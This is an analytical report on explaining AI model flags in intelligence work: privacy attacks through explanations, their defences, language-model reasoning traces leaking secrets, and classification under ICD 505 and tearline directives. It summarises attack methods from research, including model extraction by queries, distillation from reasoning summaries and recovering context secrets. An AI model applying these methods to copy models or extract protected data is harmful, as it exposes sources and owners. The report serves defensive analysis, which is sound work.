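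Removing the sensitive input does not always protect it. Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations of models that had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated with it. In the factory's case, shipping records and emails reflect the same purchases, so the contributions that remain may still reveal something about the emails.

A more immediate problem is that readers can work out a withheld contribution by subtraction. Suppose the officer blacks out the emails' contribution but leaves the starting value of 0.10, the radar images' 0.29, the shipping records' 0.11 and the score of 0.94. Any reader can compute 0.94 - 0.10 - 0.29 - 0.11 = 0.44 and learn that a source too sensitive to name supplied more than half of the rise in the score. An officer who withholds one contribution therefore has to withhold or blur at least one other number in the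 sum.

### Why switching explanations off does not stop every attack

An agency might decide to have the model return only scores, without explanations. Whether this works depends on how an attacker would have obtained the explanations, and Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways.

| Route to the explanation | How it could happen with the factory model | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives it to the attacker | A dishonest contractor submits sites and receives an explanation of each score | Coarser explanations, limits on queries |
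| The attacker derives it | The contractor gets only scores, but changes one input at a time and works out the contributions | Hiding exact scores |
| It leaks after a legitimate release | Someone steals the explanation written for the judge | Access control, encryption, early deletion |
| The attacker has privileged access | A developer uses measurements from the training system | Restricting and logging developers' access |
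| The agency releases a simplified model | A set of rules that approximates the whole model gets out | Testing for leaks before release |

Turning off explanations fully closes only the first route. For the second, an attacker only needs to change an input and see how the score changes, as in the earlier three-weight model, where raising one input by 1 raised the score by 0.8. Attackers have also trained their own copy of a model and generated explanations from the copy. In one image-reconstruction study, explanations made this way improved the attack on a model that offered none. Reports that people already hold and simplified models already released remain dangerous after explanations are turned off.

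The agency can go further and return only "flag" or "no flag", which makes the model harder to copy. In the digit experiment, making a copy took 10 queries with gradients but 1,000 with labels alone. However, an analyst who sees only a flag can't tell a score of 0.81 from one of 0.99, or check whether the model is working properly.

The third route matters most for the factory draft, because four of its five intended readers will hold a document and have no need to query the model. The model's software cannot protect a page in a judge's safe, so the agency has to treat the explanation itself as sensitive, with rules on who may open it, how long they keep it and who checks the log.

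### Defences and what they cost

No defence protects the model, its training data and the input behind a report all at once.

| Defence | Leak it reduces | Leak it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser reasons | Extraction and inversion from one report | Attackers who can submit many inputs | Readers lose the exact proportions |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Membership inference | Extraction and inversion, unless tests show otherwise | Distorted contributions |
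| Training with a formal privacy guarantee | Membership inference | Extraction, and inversion of new inputs | A less accurate model |
| Query limits | Extraction by repeated queries | Attacks that need few queries, and leaked reports | Analysts can run fewer checks |
| Access control and early deletion | Leaks after release | Authorised readers who misuse the system | Fewer people can review the reason |

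Coarser reasons are the easiest to understand. Suppose the three-weight model reports a contribution above 4 as "high", one between 1 and 4 as "medium" and anything lower as "low". A reader who knows that the inputs are 2, 1 and 4 learns only that the first weight is between 0.5 and 2, the second is below 1 and the third is above 1. The reader still knows which input counted most. An attacker who can query the model could raise the first input until its label changes to "high", which happens just above 5, and calculate the first weight as 4 / 5 = 0.8. Broad labels are therefore better suited to the judge and the policy official than to a contractor whose account allows queries.

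Ben Hmida and colleagues tested finer adjustments on 15 explanation methods. They tuned the settings of some methods, and for others they clipped extreme contributions, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. These measures cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and reduced usefulness by an average of at most 3.3 per cent.

The tests measured usefulness only by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that was identical for every image would score perfectly. This measure can miss distortions that mislead a reader. With the earlier contributions of 1.6, -0.3 and 6.0, clipping at 2 gives 1.6, -0.3 and 2.0. Setting anything under 0.5 to zero then gives 1.6, 0 and 2.0, and a little noise might turn these into 1.7, 0.1 and 1.8. Division now yields a third weight of 0.45 instead of 1.5, so the protection works. But a reader would think that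 the first and third inputs mattered about equally, when the third contributed almost four times as much. The tests also used only image models and did not ask human readers what they understood.

Noise can also fail as protection. In one extraction study, visibly disturbing the explanations changed the attacker's accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points. In another study, the defender disturbed only the model's confidence scores, and the attackers used the explanations instead. An attacker who can request the same explanation repeatedly can also average the noise away. Averaging 100 independent copies shrinks noise with a typical size of 0.5 to 0.05. The agency can prevent this by storing the first noisy version and returning it every time.

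Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what a model can reveal about any one training record, whereas the measures above are supported only by test results. It usually adds noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, means stronger protection. At ε = 1, an attack with a 1 per cent false alarm rate has at most about a 2.7 per cent chance of detecting a given training record. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

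Differential privacy reduces accuracy. In the experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues, the brainwave model was right 96 per cent of the time with ordinary training, 90 per cent at ε = 10 and 82 per cent at ε = 1. The accuracy of a second model, which located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, fell from 100 per cent to 86 per cent and then 40 per cent at the same settings. An intelligence service would be unlikely to accept a missile-fuel model that had lost more than half its accuracy, though more training data might reduce the loss.

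An explanation of a privately trained model keeps the model's privacy guarantee if it is computed from the model alone, but not if it also uses the original training records. This probably helps explain why counterfactuals still strengthened most attacks on Ezzeddine and colleagues' privately trained models, since their counterfactual generator used the training data. The size of the effect is uncertain because some attacks without counterfactuals did worse than random guessing would on an evenly split test, which may exaggerate the improvement. Researchers can also add noise with a formal privacy guarantee to the explanation method, and private counterfactuals have reduced extraction towards the level an attacker reaches without counterfactuals.

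The guarantee covers only the records it was designed for. It does not stop anyone from copying the model, and it does not hide the factory's emails, because the factory is a new input that was never in the training data.

Query limits may work better inside an intelligence service than on a public website, where an attacker can spread queries across 50 accounts. Every account on a classified system belongs to a named person with a clearance. Limits still do little against an attack that needs only 10 queries, so the agency also has to look at what people ask. A contractor who submits the same site 40 times, changing one input slightly each time, is probably trying to work out how the model's output depends on its inputs.

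These results favour replacing the numbers in the factory draft with broad labels for every reader except the analyst. The counterfactual's 0.71 should also be removed, because it reveals an exact point near the flagging threshold and helps few readers make a decision.

### Reasons written by a language model

Using a language model to write the explanations adds two problems, because the model itself may be worth copying and its output may reveal the secret information it has to read.

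Someone can copy a model by training a second model on its answers. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported attempts to copy their models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that copying works much better with the reasoning trace, the steps that many models write out before they answer, as well as the answers. For this reason, companies often show users only a summary of the trace.

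Summaries of a model's reasoning don't prevent copying. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to invent plausible working from the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. A small model trained on the invented working solved 52.4 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4 per cent when trained on the answers and summaries alone. Part of that gap may exist because training on answers and summaries made the small model worse, as another small model in the study got worse when trained on answers only. The researchers used about 10,000 questions, so a handful of leaked flag explanations would not be enough to copy a model this way, but an archive of every explanation a service had written might be.

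The danger to the evidence is more pressing. To write about the factory, a language model needs the evidence in its context, the text it receives along with the request. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave openly available models fictional personal profiles and told them to use placeholders such as "name" instead of private details in their reasoning traces. Seven of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1 per cent of traces or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 per cent of traces contained at least one private detail. Making the models reason for longer reduced the private information in their final answers but increased it in their traces. When the researchers replaced the private details in each trace before the model answered, the privacy of its answers improved by about 3 percentage points on average, but the share of appropriate information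 it provided fell by about 8 points.

Those models are old, but the problem persists. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, placed invented hospital, tax and insurance records in the context of newer models, with instructions to protect them. Depending on the model, protected details appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3 to 49 per cent of replies. Adding an instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference. Showing readers a summary of the reasoning does not prevent leaks either. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes a Google model that almost never revealed a password in its answers but often revealed it in summaries of its reasoning.

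Even a short and careful answer can reveal a protected fact. Some of the models Otroshi Shahreza tested correctly answered yes or no when asked whether a patient had a particular diagnosis, and a filter looking for names and numbers would not catch those answers. One model refused to answer a question about mental illness for 75 per cent of the patients who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 per cent of those who didn't, so a refusal suggested that the patient had one. If a policy official asks a service's chatbot whether intercepted mail contributed to the factory flag, the chatbot has to give the same reply whether it did or not.

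Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a secret in the context can slightly alter a model's answers to unrelated requests. With enough of these answers, they could often recover a short secret number that the model would not state when asked. The attacker must know which model it is and how long the secret is, and must be able to practise on the same model. The attack also needs instructions that single out the secret for protection. A judge who has only one printed paragraph could not carry it out.

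Filters reduce the more obvious leaks, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several and found none that worked best for every model. A filter that looks for particular words also can't catch a refusal that itself reveals information.

Keeping the secret out of the model's context is more reliable. The language model that writes for the policy official would receive the broad labels for the radar images and shipping records, but not the emails or any result computed from them, so it could not reveal them in its reasoning, answers or refusals. But its paragraph would explain the flag using only the weaker evidence, and would read as though that were the whole explanation. If the reader is allowed to know that other evidence contributed, an official who knows about the emails would have to add that.

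## Setting the classification of the model, its outputs and its explanations

An officer has to mark the factory draft with a classification before it can go to any of its readers. Besides the damage the draft's contents could do, the officer has to consider the data the model has been exposed to, even if none of it concerned this factory. This second consideration comes from ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US directive known as ICD 505, which Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed on 17 January 2025.

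### Who decides the marking

An original classification authority is an official authorized in writing to classify information for the first time. Under ICD 505, this official decides how sensitive a model, its contents, its outputs and its processes are. The official can record these decisions in a security classification guide. For the factory model, the guide might list the model's existence as unclassified, its weights as Secret and its training images as Top Secret. The officer with the draft is a derivative classifier, who applies these decisions and can't make new ones.

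Each agency's chief AI officer must separately determine whether each model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" any of the classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its outputs take the highest classification of any of that data and the most restrictive control markings. Control markings limit who may receive information at a given level, for example by excluding foreigners. If the model lacks that potential, staff classify its outputs as they would comparable material that people produced without AI.

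Staff may depart from the highest-level default only if established classification guidance supports a different marking for the output. An officer who finds the default absurd in a particular case therefore can't pick a lower marking unless the guide has an entry that covers that kind of output.

The officer must also consider classification by compilation, which means classifying a collection more highly than its items. Executive Order 13526 allows this when the items together reveal a connection that none reveals alone. This rule formalizes the mosaic argument. A list of 4,000 flags could therefore be Secret even if each flag were unclassified.

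### A flag on a picture anyone can buy

Suppose the service also has an image model, which its developers trained on 200,000 commercial photographs and 5,000 Top Secret satellite images. The model processes a commercial photograph of the port, in which any buyer can count the six tanks by the north fence. It draws a box around the tanks and labels them "storage tanks, 0.97".

If the chief AI officer has found that the model could reveal its training images, the box, label and score are Top Secret by default, and so is a saliency map or a sentence explaining the label. The photograph stays unclassified. So the policy official, who is cleared to Secret, may count the tanks in the photograph but may not learn that the model marked them.

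Control markings can further reduce the number of people who can read an output. Suppose the secret images came from two compartments. Of the service's 200 analysts, 60 have access to one, 50 to the other and 12 to both. If the model's note about tanks in a commercial photograph carries both compartments' markings, only those 12 analysts can read it.

The default is more reasonable than this example suggests, because nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether it contains something the model memorised. If the photograph showed only the blurred edge of one tank, a score of 0.97 might mean that the model was trained on a sharp secret image of the same yard. But the tanks in this photograph are in plain view, so the box adds almost nothing to what a reader can already see.

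The service has several ways to lower the marking. For example, if its chief AI officer tests the model and finds that it can't reasonably be expected to reveal the secret images, the flag gets the same classification as an analyst's note about the photograph. That note might still be Secret if it showed which factories interest the service.

Alternatively, the original classification authority could add entries to the guide. One might make boxes and labels on commercial photographs unclassified, another might make exact scores Secret, and a third might keep any comparison with a training image Top Secret. The explanation would then be classified higher than the flag it explains, because it contains more of what the model learned. This would help the policy official, who could see that the model had marked the tanks and its confidence score, but not which earlier sites they resembled.

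An analyst could also study the photograph and write a description without using the model's output. This would give the official a reason to believe the tanks exist, but would not explain why the model flagged them. A separate model trained only on releasable data could provide similar evidence.

### Testing what a model could reveal

ICD 505 doesn't set a threshold for "reasonable potential". It requires the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community to develop guidelines for the test. ODNI says its public *Policies* page covers active, unclassified policies, and the page lists no policy guidance numbered under ICD 505. If the guidelines exist, they are probably classified or internal.

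Testers can borrow methods from the research on leaks. With a language model, they can supply the opening of a Top Secret report and see whether the model continues it correctly. With a model that only produces scores, they can try membership inference.

Planted markers give a cleaner measurement because the testers know what the model should not be able to reproduce. Suppose the developers add an invented report to a language model's training data, with a sentence that gives an imaginary plant a random six-digit file number. After training, the testers rank all 1,000,000 possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each one in that sentence. If the model had learned nothing about the planted number, the chance of it ranking in the top three would be three in a million, so if it ranks third, the model has almost certainly memorised it.

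Failing to recover any markers is weaker evidence. If a model could reveal 3 per cent of its records, a test with 100 independent markers would still recover none of them about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 5,000 secret records in the training data, 3 per cent would be 150 records. The markers also have to resemble the real records. An invented report that appears once in the training data is a poor guide to a real passage that appears in 20 reports, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Developers must record the markers so that nobody later mistakes an invented report for a real one. ICD 505 already calls for standards on documenting synthetic training data.

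The test has to cover explanations as well as flags. A model that returns only scores might pass, but it would fail if its explanations displayed similar training images. An agency that adds an explanation feature to an approved model therefore needs to retest the model, or the feature could put Top Secret details into outputs that staff mark as unclassified.

ICD 505 also leaves unclear how much access the testers should assume. It refers to data to which the model "has been exposed by an authorized recipient of that intelligence". The recipient is probably the person who supplied the data, but could also be the person who gets the data out of the model. In that case, the testers might need no more access than an ordinary user has.

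When several agencies share a model, its testers should assume that an attacker can query a copy without limit and without leaving a record, as anyone who has the weights can. The main statute on AI policy for the intelligence agencies is section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. In December 2025, Congress passed a law that amends this statute and requires agencies to promote sharing of commonly used AI, including model weights, so far as protecting sources and methods allows.

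If the agency wrongly passes a model, staff may put secret data into a report with a low marking, and they can't take it back from everyone who has read it. If the agency wrongly fails a model, the harm continues every day, usually without the agency noticing. Four of the factory's five readers may get no explanation, and fewer people can check whether the model works. Analysts may also start retyping the model's findings as their own observations, which hides the model's part in them.

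Executive Order 13526 requires officials to choose the lower classification when they have significant doubt about which level is right. ICD 505 instead assigns the highest level to any model that could reveal secrets. The stricter rule is easier to defend for a language model that can repeat whole paragraphs than for a model that draws boxes on photographs.

The answer can also change over time, because new attacks may succeed where old ones failed and a retrained model may memorise different records. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep testing their models for shifts in performance, but sets no schedule for repeating the reveal-or-recreate test. Agencies must give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

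The directive's record-keeping rules can help here. Agencies must audit their models periodically, and their staff must be able to verify the results. They must also document each model in a central registry that overseers can use too. Sensitive entries may go into separate registries. Under ICD 505, the community's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains. If each entry listed the data the model had seen and the date and result of its last test, an agency borrowing the model would know how to mark its outputs. ODNI can also step in when two agencies reach different conclusions about the same model.

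### Building a model that is easier to explain

Much of this difficulty depends on which data the developers choose to train the model on, and whether they let any secret data into its weights.

| Design | Marking of the outputs | What an explanation can include | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | The highest level in the training data, unless the model passes the test or a guide allows less | Everything for a fully cleared analyst, little for others | Probably the highest |
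| A separate model for each level | Up to the level of that model's data | Full reasons at each level, but for different scores | Lower for models with less data |
| A main model plus one trained only on releasable data | High for the main model, low for the releasable one | Full reasons for the releasable model's score only | Main model unaffected, but the other misses some sites |
| Releasable training data, with secret data supplied at query time | Depends on the data supplied with each query | Training examples for everyone, secret inputs for few | Loses patterns that appear only in secret training data |

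If each classification level has its own model, readers at different levels can receive different answers about the same site. A Top Secret model might give the factory 0.94, while a Secret model without the emails scores it below the 0.80 threshold. The policy official would see no flag, while colleagues with higher clearances prepared to act on one. If the official then learned about the flag, they might infer that it came from Top Secret evidence.

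A releasable model works well for the tanks. If it also marks them in the commercial photograph, the service can publish the box, the score, the saliency map and even the training examples. These explain the releasable model's score, but the main model may have marked the tanks for different reasons. It might have recognised the yard from a secret image, while the releasable model responded to the tanks' round shape. The service could accurately tell the official that a model trained on commercial photographs also marked the tanks, and then give that model's reasons.

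The service should also avoid running the releasable model only on sites that the main model has flagged. A list of those runs would reveal which sites it had flagged, even if every photograph and score on the list were unclassified. Running the releasable model on every industrial site in the region would hide which ones were flagged.

Developers can measure the loss of accuracy by testing both models on the same sites. If the main model finds 90 of 100 known plants at an acceptable false alarm rate, and the releasable model finds 75 of those 90, about one in six of the main model's correct flags would have no releasable explanation of this kind. The sites that the releasable model misses are likely to include those where secret collection mattered most.

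Supplying classified data only at query time keeps it out of the model's weights. The image model would be trained on commercial photographs and process a Top Secret image only when an analyst submitted one. The output for that image would need a high marking, but a later output for a commercial photograph would not. ICD 505 supports this approach by requiring AI to carry forward the handling rules of the data it analyses, where feasible, and to keep outputs traceable to their inputs.

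However, the directive doesn't define "exposed". Under a literal reading, a single Top Secret query could count as permanent exposure. A model with fixed weights and no stored history would still pass the test, since it couldn't reveal the earlier image. It would fail if the system saved past conversations for later use or developers retrained it on analysts' queries. The system also has to run on a network approved for the secret data, even if the model itself is public.

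This design can't strengthen weak evidence. In the factory case, the score without the emails averages 0.34, far below the threshold. The service could give the policy official a Secret version of the calculation, but that version would contain no flag to explain.

A model that was not trained on intercepted emails may also be bad at interpreting them. Developers could train it on emails released in court cases or on invented ones, but neither would contain every pattern found in real intercepts. This is less of a problem for general-purpose language models, which can read emails they were not trained on.

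A model is easiest to explain when its training data contains nothing secret. The service can then describe the training data and typical errors to every reader, and has to hide only the secret inputs in each case. Including secret data in training makes sense when tests show a large gain in accuracy, but the service should weigh that gain against the explanations it will no longer be able to give.

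### Telling readers that a model was involved

ICD 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. The policy official would learn from such a notice that a model had helped to identify the factory. That would at least prompt the official to ask about the model, but the notice would not explain which model was used or why it pointed to the factory.

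Agencies may leave out the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent its use. This exception should rarely apply, because US agencies openly describe their use of AI, and "AI contributed to this assessment" reveals little that an adversary doesn't already assume. The notice could reveal more when a report draws on a huge volume of messages in an obscure language, since it might confirm that the agency can process them automatically.

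The notice rule doesn't require agencies to record when they use the exception or to tell the reader later. The same part of ICD 505 requires that intelligence staff be able to challenge and reject a model's findings where appropriate. An analyst who doesn't know that a finding came from a model is unlikely to challenge it on that ground. An agency that withholds the notice should therefore at least log the decision where a cleared reviewer can see it.

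"Substantially influenced" also leaves room for judgment. If the image model flags a photograph and an analyst counts the tanks in it unaided, the count is the analyst's work. A notice still seems right, because the model's flag determined which of thousands of factories the service examined. Federal News Network reported that a separate sourcing standard, which ODNI signed in December 2024, covers how agencies cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

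### Whether ICD 505 still applies

ICD 505 refers repeatedly to a policy that is no longer in force. The Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, along with a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

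ICD 505 relies on NSM-25 for its stated goals, its impact assessments and the minimum contents of its risk management framework. Its rules on classification, audits, the model registry and notices to recipients don't mention NSM-25. For its legal authority, the directive cites the National Security Act, a 2022 law on AI policy for the intelligence agencies and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence activities.

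The better reading is that ICD 505 remains in force, except for the parts that depend on NSM-25. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance comes out, which would be odd if it had already cancelled them. One could still argue that ICD 505 is itself "associated guidance", since one of its stated purposes is to advance NSM-25's goals.

ODNI's website offers some support for this reading, because it still listed ICD 505 after the memorandum. The listing appeared under a notice that ODNI's policies were under review for compliance with executive direction, but that notice predates NSPM-11, so it doesn't show that ODNI had begun to revise the directive in response. The listing is not conclusive, because the intelligence agencies' *AI Ethics* page also still listed NSM-25's companion framework, which the memorandum almost certainly rescinded.

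NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though officials may have issued one privately. In mid-September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described the agencies' response mainly as reorganisation, including a planned AI centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). The memorandum also called for standard testing methods by 3 October, at the appropriate classification. These could include a method for the reveal-or-recreate test, although the memorandum doesn't mention it.

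ODNI may issue a replacement for ICD 505. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March, before NSPM-11, that the office was developing a new policy framework and standards. The current Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

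Section 3334m limits what Clayton can remove. It requires the Director to maintain AI policies, review them every year and set rules on when agencies test models for attacks on privacy. Since December 2025 it has also required risk-proportionate testing standards that cover transparency and accountability, among other things. It doesn't require the reveal-or-recreate test or the highest-level default, so the Director could change either without going to Congress.

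Commentators on NSPM-11 disagree mainly about whether faster adoption will weaken safeguards. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the effort to recruit technical staff. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 lacks a framework like NSM-25's, which banned certain uses and set minimum safeguards for others. EPIC is right about the text, but the governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered could restore some of those safeguards.

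In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials see less of a break. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards and brings testing inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change but doubts that the administration will keep the memorandum's commitments on accountability. Outsiders can't yet check whether he is right because there is no public governance policy.

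NSPM-11 makes the question of how to classify a model's outputs more pressing, though neither the White House's case nor these criticisms address it. The memorandum orders the agencies to set up exchanges of data and models that users can reach from several separately secured networks. If a model trained on Top Secret images is copied to a Secret network, whatever it has memorised is copied too. Under ICD 505, the copy may run there only if the network is approved for everything the model could reasonably reveal.

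## Writing one explanation for readers with different clearances

An officer who knows how to mark each part of the factory explanation still has to write it for readers who are allowed to see only some of those parts. A tiered explanation is one explanation written in several versions, each containing only what one group of readers is allowed to see. US intelligence agencies have written ordinary reports this way for years, and four ODNI directives describe how to do it.

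### How agencies sanitise ordinary reports

ODNI's directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209, 2012) requires agencies to write tearlines for the widest possible readership and to keep their facts and judgments consistent with the original report. Its directive *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208, 2017) applies the same rule to every sanitised product and also requires confidence levels and the language of probability to match. If the full report concludes that the factory "very likely" makes missile fuel, the unclassified version must also use "very likely".

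The rule stops an agency from giving different readers different judgments, but it can leave some readers with little evidence for the judgment they see. The model scores the factory at 0.94 with all its inputs and 0.34 without the emails. Suppose it gives 0.15 with the shipping records alone. Every version will say "very likely", although the evidence shown to some readers will be far too weak to support it.

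ICD 209 allows a tearline to leave out details that identify a source. It also exempts counterintelligence, covert action, compartmented intelligence, material from sensitive foreign services, information that a foreign government supplied with restrictions, and anything a court order keeps from release. An agency head can exempt other items if the Director of National Intelligence agrees beforehand. The intercepted emails qualify both because they are compartmented and because they identify a source. ICD 209 does not list the inner workings of a model, so an officer who wants to leave them out probably has to treat them as operational information about a source or ask for an exemption.

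Some threat reports are under originator control, which bars recipients from passing them on without the producing agency's consent, and these must generally go out with a tearline attached. For other reports, an agency can request a tearline on a reader's behalf, stating who will use it and why. The originating agency generally has to answer a routine request within seven calendar days and an urgent one within 24 hours. A request is urgent only if it concerns an imminent threat to the United States or its people. A request about the factory would therefore be routine, and a cargo could leave port before the answer came. The requester may propose wording, which the originating agency has to try to accommodate but can reject. An agency that refuses to write a tearline must give its reasons, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head and ultimately to the Director.

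The directive also prescribes words for a source's credibility, but only for unevaluated threats inside the United States, such as a tip about an attack on a named city. The tearline for such a threat must be unclassified. It must call the source's credibility "undetermined" if the agency has too little information to assess it, or call the source "potentially credible" if the agency has some basis for that judgment. These terms would not apply to a factory abroad, and they are too coarse for a model with a known record, because a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time could both count as potentially credible.

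ICD 209 also requires an agency to tell tearline recipients promptly when its assessment of a source's credibility changes. This rule would be more useful for models. If testers find in June that the factory model has become less accurate, the agency should tell everyone who received an explanation in March.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), issued in 2015, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote to each judgment that depends on a source, with an identifier that lets a cleared reader find the original. A source descriptor covers what affects the source's quality, such as its access, its possible bias, the age of its information and the chance that the target is deceiving it. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement about all the sources together, including which ones matter most to the main judgments, much as feature attribution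 uses numbers to show which inputs mattered most to a model's output.

Sanitised copies should keep this information in a modified form where possible. In a report with a tearline, the endnotes go between the full text and the tearline, so a reader who receives only the tearline doesn't see them. A source's standard identifier can stay in even a heavily sanitised copy, because these identifiers are unclassified numbers. An officer could put the same kind of number on every version of the factory explanation, so that a reader who later gains access can find the fuller one.

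ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (ICD 710, 2013) requires originators to separate sources and methods from the substance, as appropriate, when a report carries restrictive controls. Every paragraph needs its own marking, and writers should avoid mixing controlled and uncontrolled information in one paragraph. The sentence "Emails and shipping records both point to a large order of mixers" would limit the unclassified shipping records to readers with access to the emails' compartment. If each source has its own paragraph, the officer can delete one paragraph without changing the others.

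That layout's single-source paragraphs leave out how a model's sources affect one another. The emails added twice as much to the factory's score when the model also had the radar images and shipping records as they did on their own. An order for mixers is more suspicious at a site with the right tanks.

All four directives appear to be current. *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' dated list of the public directives, shows no later versions.

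### Citing a model as a source

ODNI's December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial information, ICS 206-01, replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which writes for open-source investigators, reports that the older version did not mention AI. The new standard requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Pangea compares the tool to a human source, treating the model's training data as the source's access and its accuracy rate as the source's reliability.

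In *ICS 206–01*, Zubic lists the details to record: the tool's name and version, its settings, the origin of its training data, and its precision and recall. For the factory model, precision is the share of flagged sites that make missile fuel, and recall is the share of all missile-fuel plants that the model finds. Similarly, Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open sources, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts who rely on an AI system's scores can now cite both the scores and how the system reached them.

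Several of these details would need sanitising. Precision reveals little, but the owner of another plant could use the recall to estimate the chance of escaping notice, and the origin of the training data might reveal that the service holds images of similar plants. Eliot Jardines, who once led ODNI's open-source work, told Federal News Network that the standard helps with this because it distinguishes cases where analysts should be completely explicit about their sources from cases where they might not want to be.

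The standard clearly applies to the factory's shipping records, which are commercial, but probably not to a model that also uses intercepted mail. Pangea Research explains that, under the standard's rule on resold data, the citation should identify the original owner and describe any changes the vendor made. This matters if the vendor used its own model to fill in missing cargo types, because part of the 0.11 credited to "shipping records" would then come from that model's estimates.

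Even a complete citation can leave the reader unable to judge reliability. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason gives an example descriptor for a text generator, consisting of the platform's name and a prompt requesting a formal report on Beijing. A reader learns what someone asked for but not how often such reports are wrong. In secret work, the prompt may also be the most sensitive line on the page, because it reveals what the intelligence service wanted to know.

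### What each way of hiding a source costs the reader

The simplest way to protect the emails is to leave them out. But the reader may then take the remaining reasons for the whole explanation, and the policy official might conclude that the model flags any site with tanks and a busy dock. The officer could add "and other intelligence", but when there are only three inputs, that phrase can become a clue. If it appears on 31 of 40 explanations, someone who collects them can work out whose mail the service reads. A standard warning on all 40 that the reasons may be incomplete avoids this problem but gives the reader no information about this factory.

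Generalising a reason weakens it as evidence, especially when the vaguer version fits many innocent sites. Suppose 100 of a region's 10,000 chemical plants make missile fuel. A particular arrangement of six tanks appears at 60 of those 100 and at 297 of the other 9,900, so a plant with that arrangement has about a 17 per cent chance of making missile fuel. "Storage tanks" appear at all 100 and at 8,910 of the others, so the chance for a plant with storage tanks is 1.1 per cent. That is barely above the 1 per cent for a plant picked at random, so the vaguer phrase, though true, gives the reader almost no reason to suspect the factory.

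Delay means giving the reader the full explanation later. This works if the secret no longer needs protection by then, for example because the service has lost its access to the mail server. It does little to protect a satellite that stays in the same orbit, since the time of an image could help the owner predict later passes even if that time were released months afterwards. A delayed explanation is no use to a policy official who must decide on sanctions this week, although a judge who hears the owner's suit a year later might be able to use it.

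An officer can also describe how reliable a source is without revealing what it is. "A source with good access to the company's purchasing, whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate" gives the reader reason to rely on the emails, but it could describe a supplier, a bank or an informant. The reader still has to trust the description. ICD 206 provides a small safeguard by requiring analysts who substantially change a source's description to say so and explain why.

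### When public evidence stands in for secret evidence

Replacing secret evidence with public evidence often takes the least information away from the reader. Under ICD 208, when reports at several classification levels give similar information with similar credibility, analysts should use the one with the lowest classification. This works for an ordinary report because a reader who wants to know, for example, whether a factory makes missile fuel can rely on either source. An explanation of a flag, however, also makes a claim about the model.

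Suppose an analyst finds that the company's published accounts show almost no fertiliser sales. The accounts are good evidence that the factory is not what its owner says it is. But they were not part of the model's input, so it would be false to tell the policy official that the model flagged the site because of low fertiliser sales.

The official could make mistakes as a result. If the company shows that the accounts contained a misprint, the official may drop the case, even though the model's score has not changed. If an analyst discovers that the March mixers went to a different site, the score should fall to 0.71, below the flagging threshold, but the official's explanation would look as sound as before. An official who comes across the accounts independently may also treat them as confirmation of the explanation, and so count the same evidence twice.

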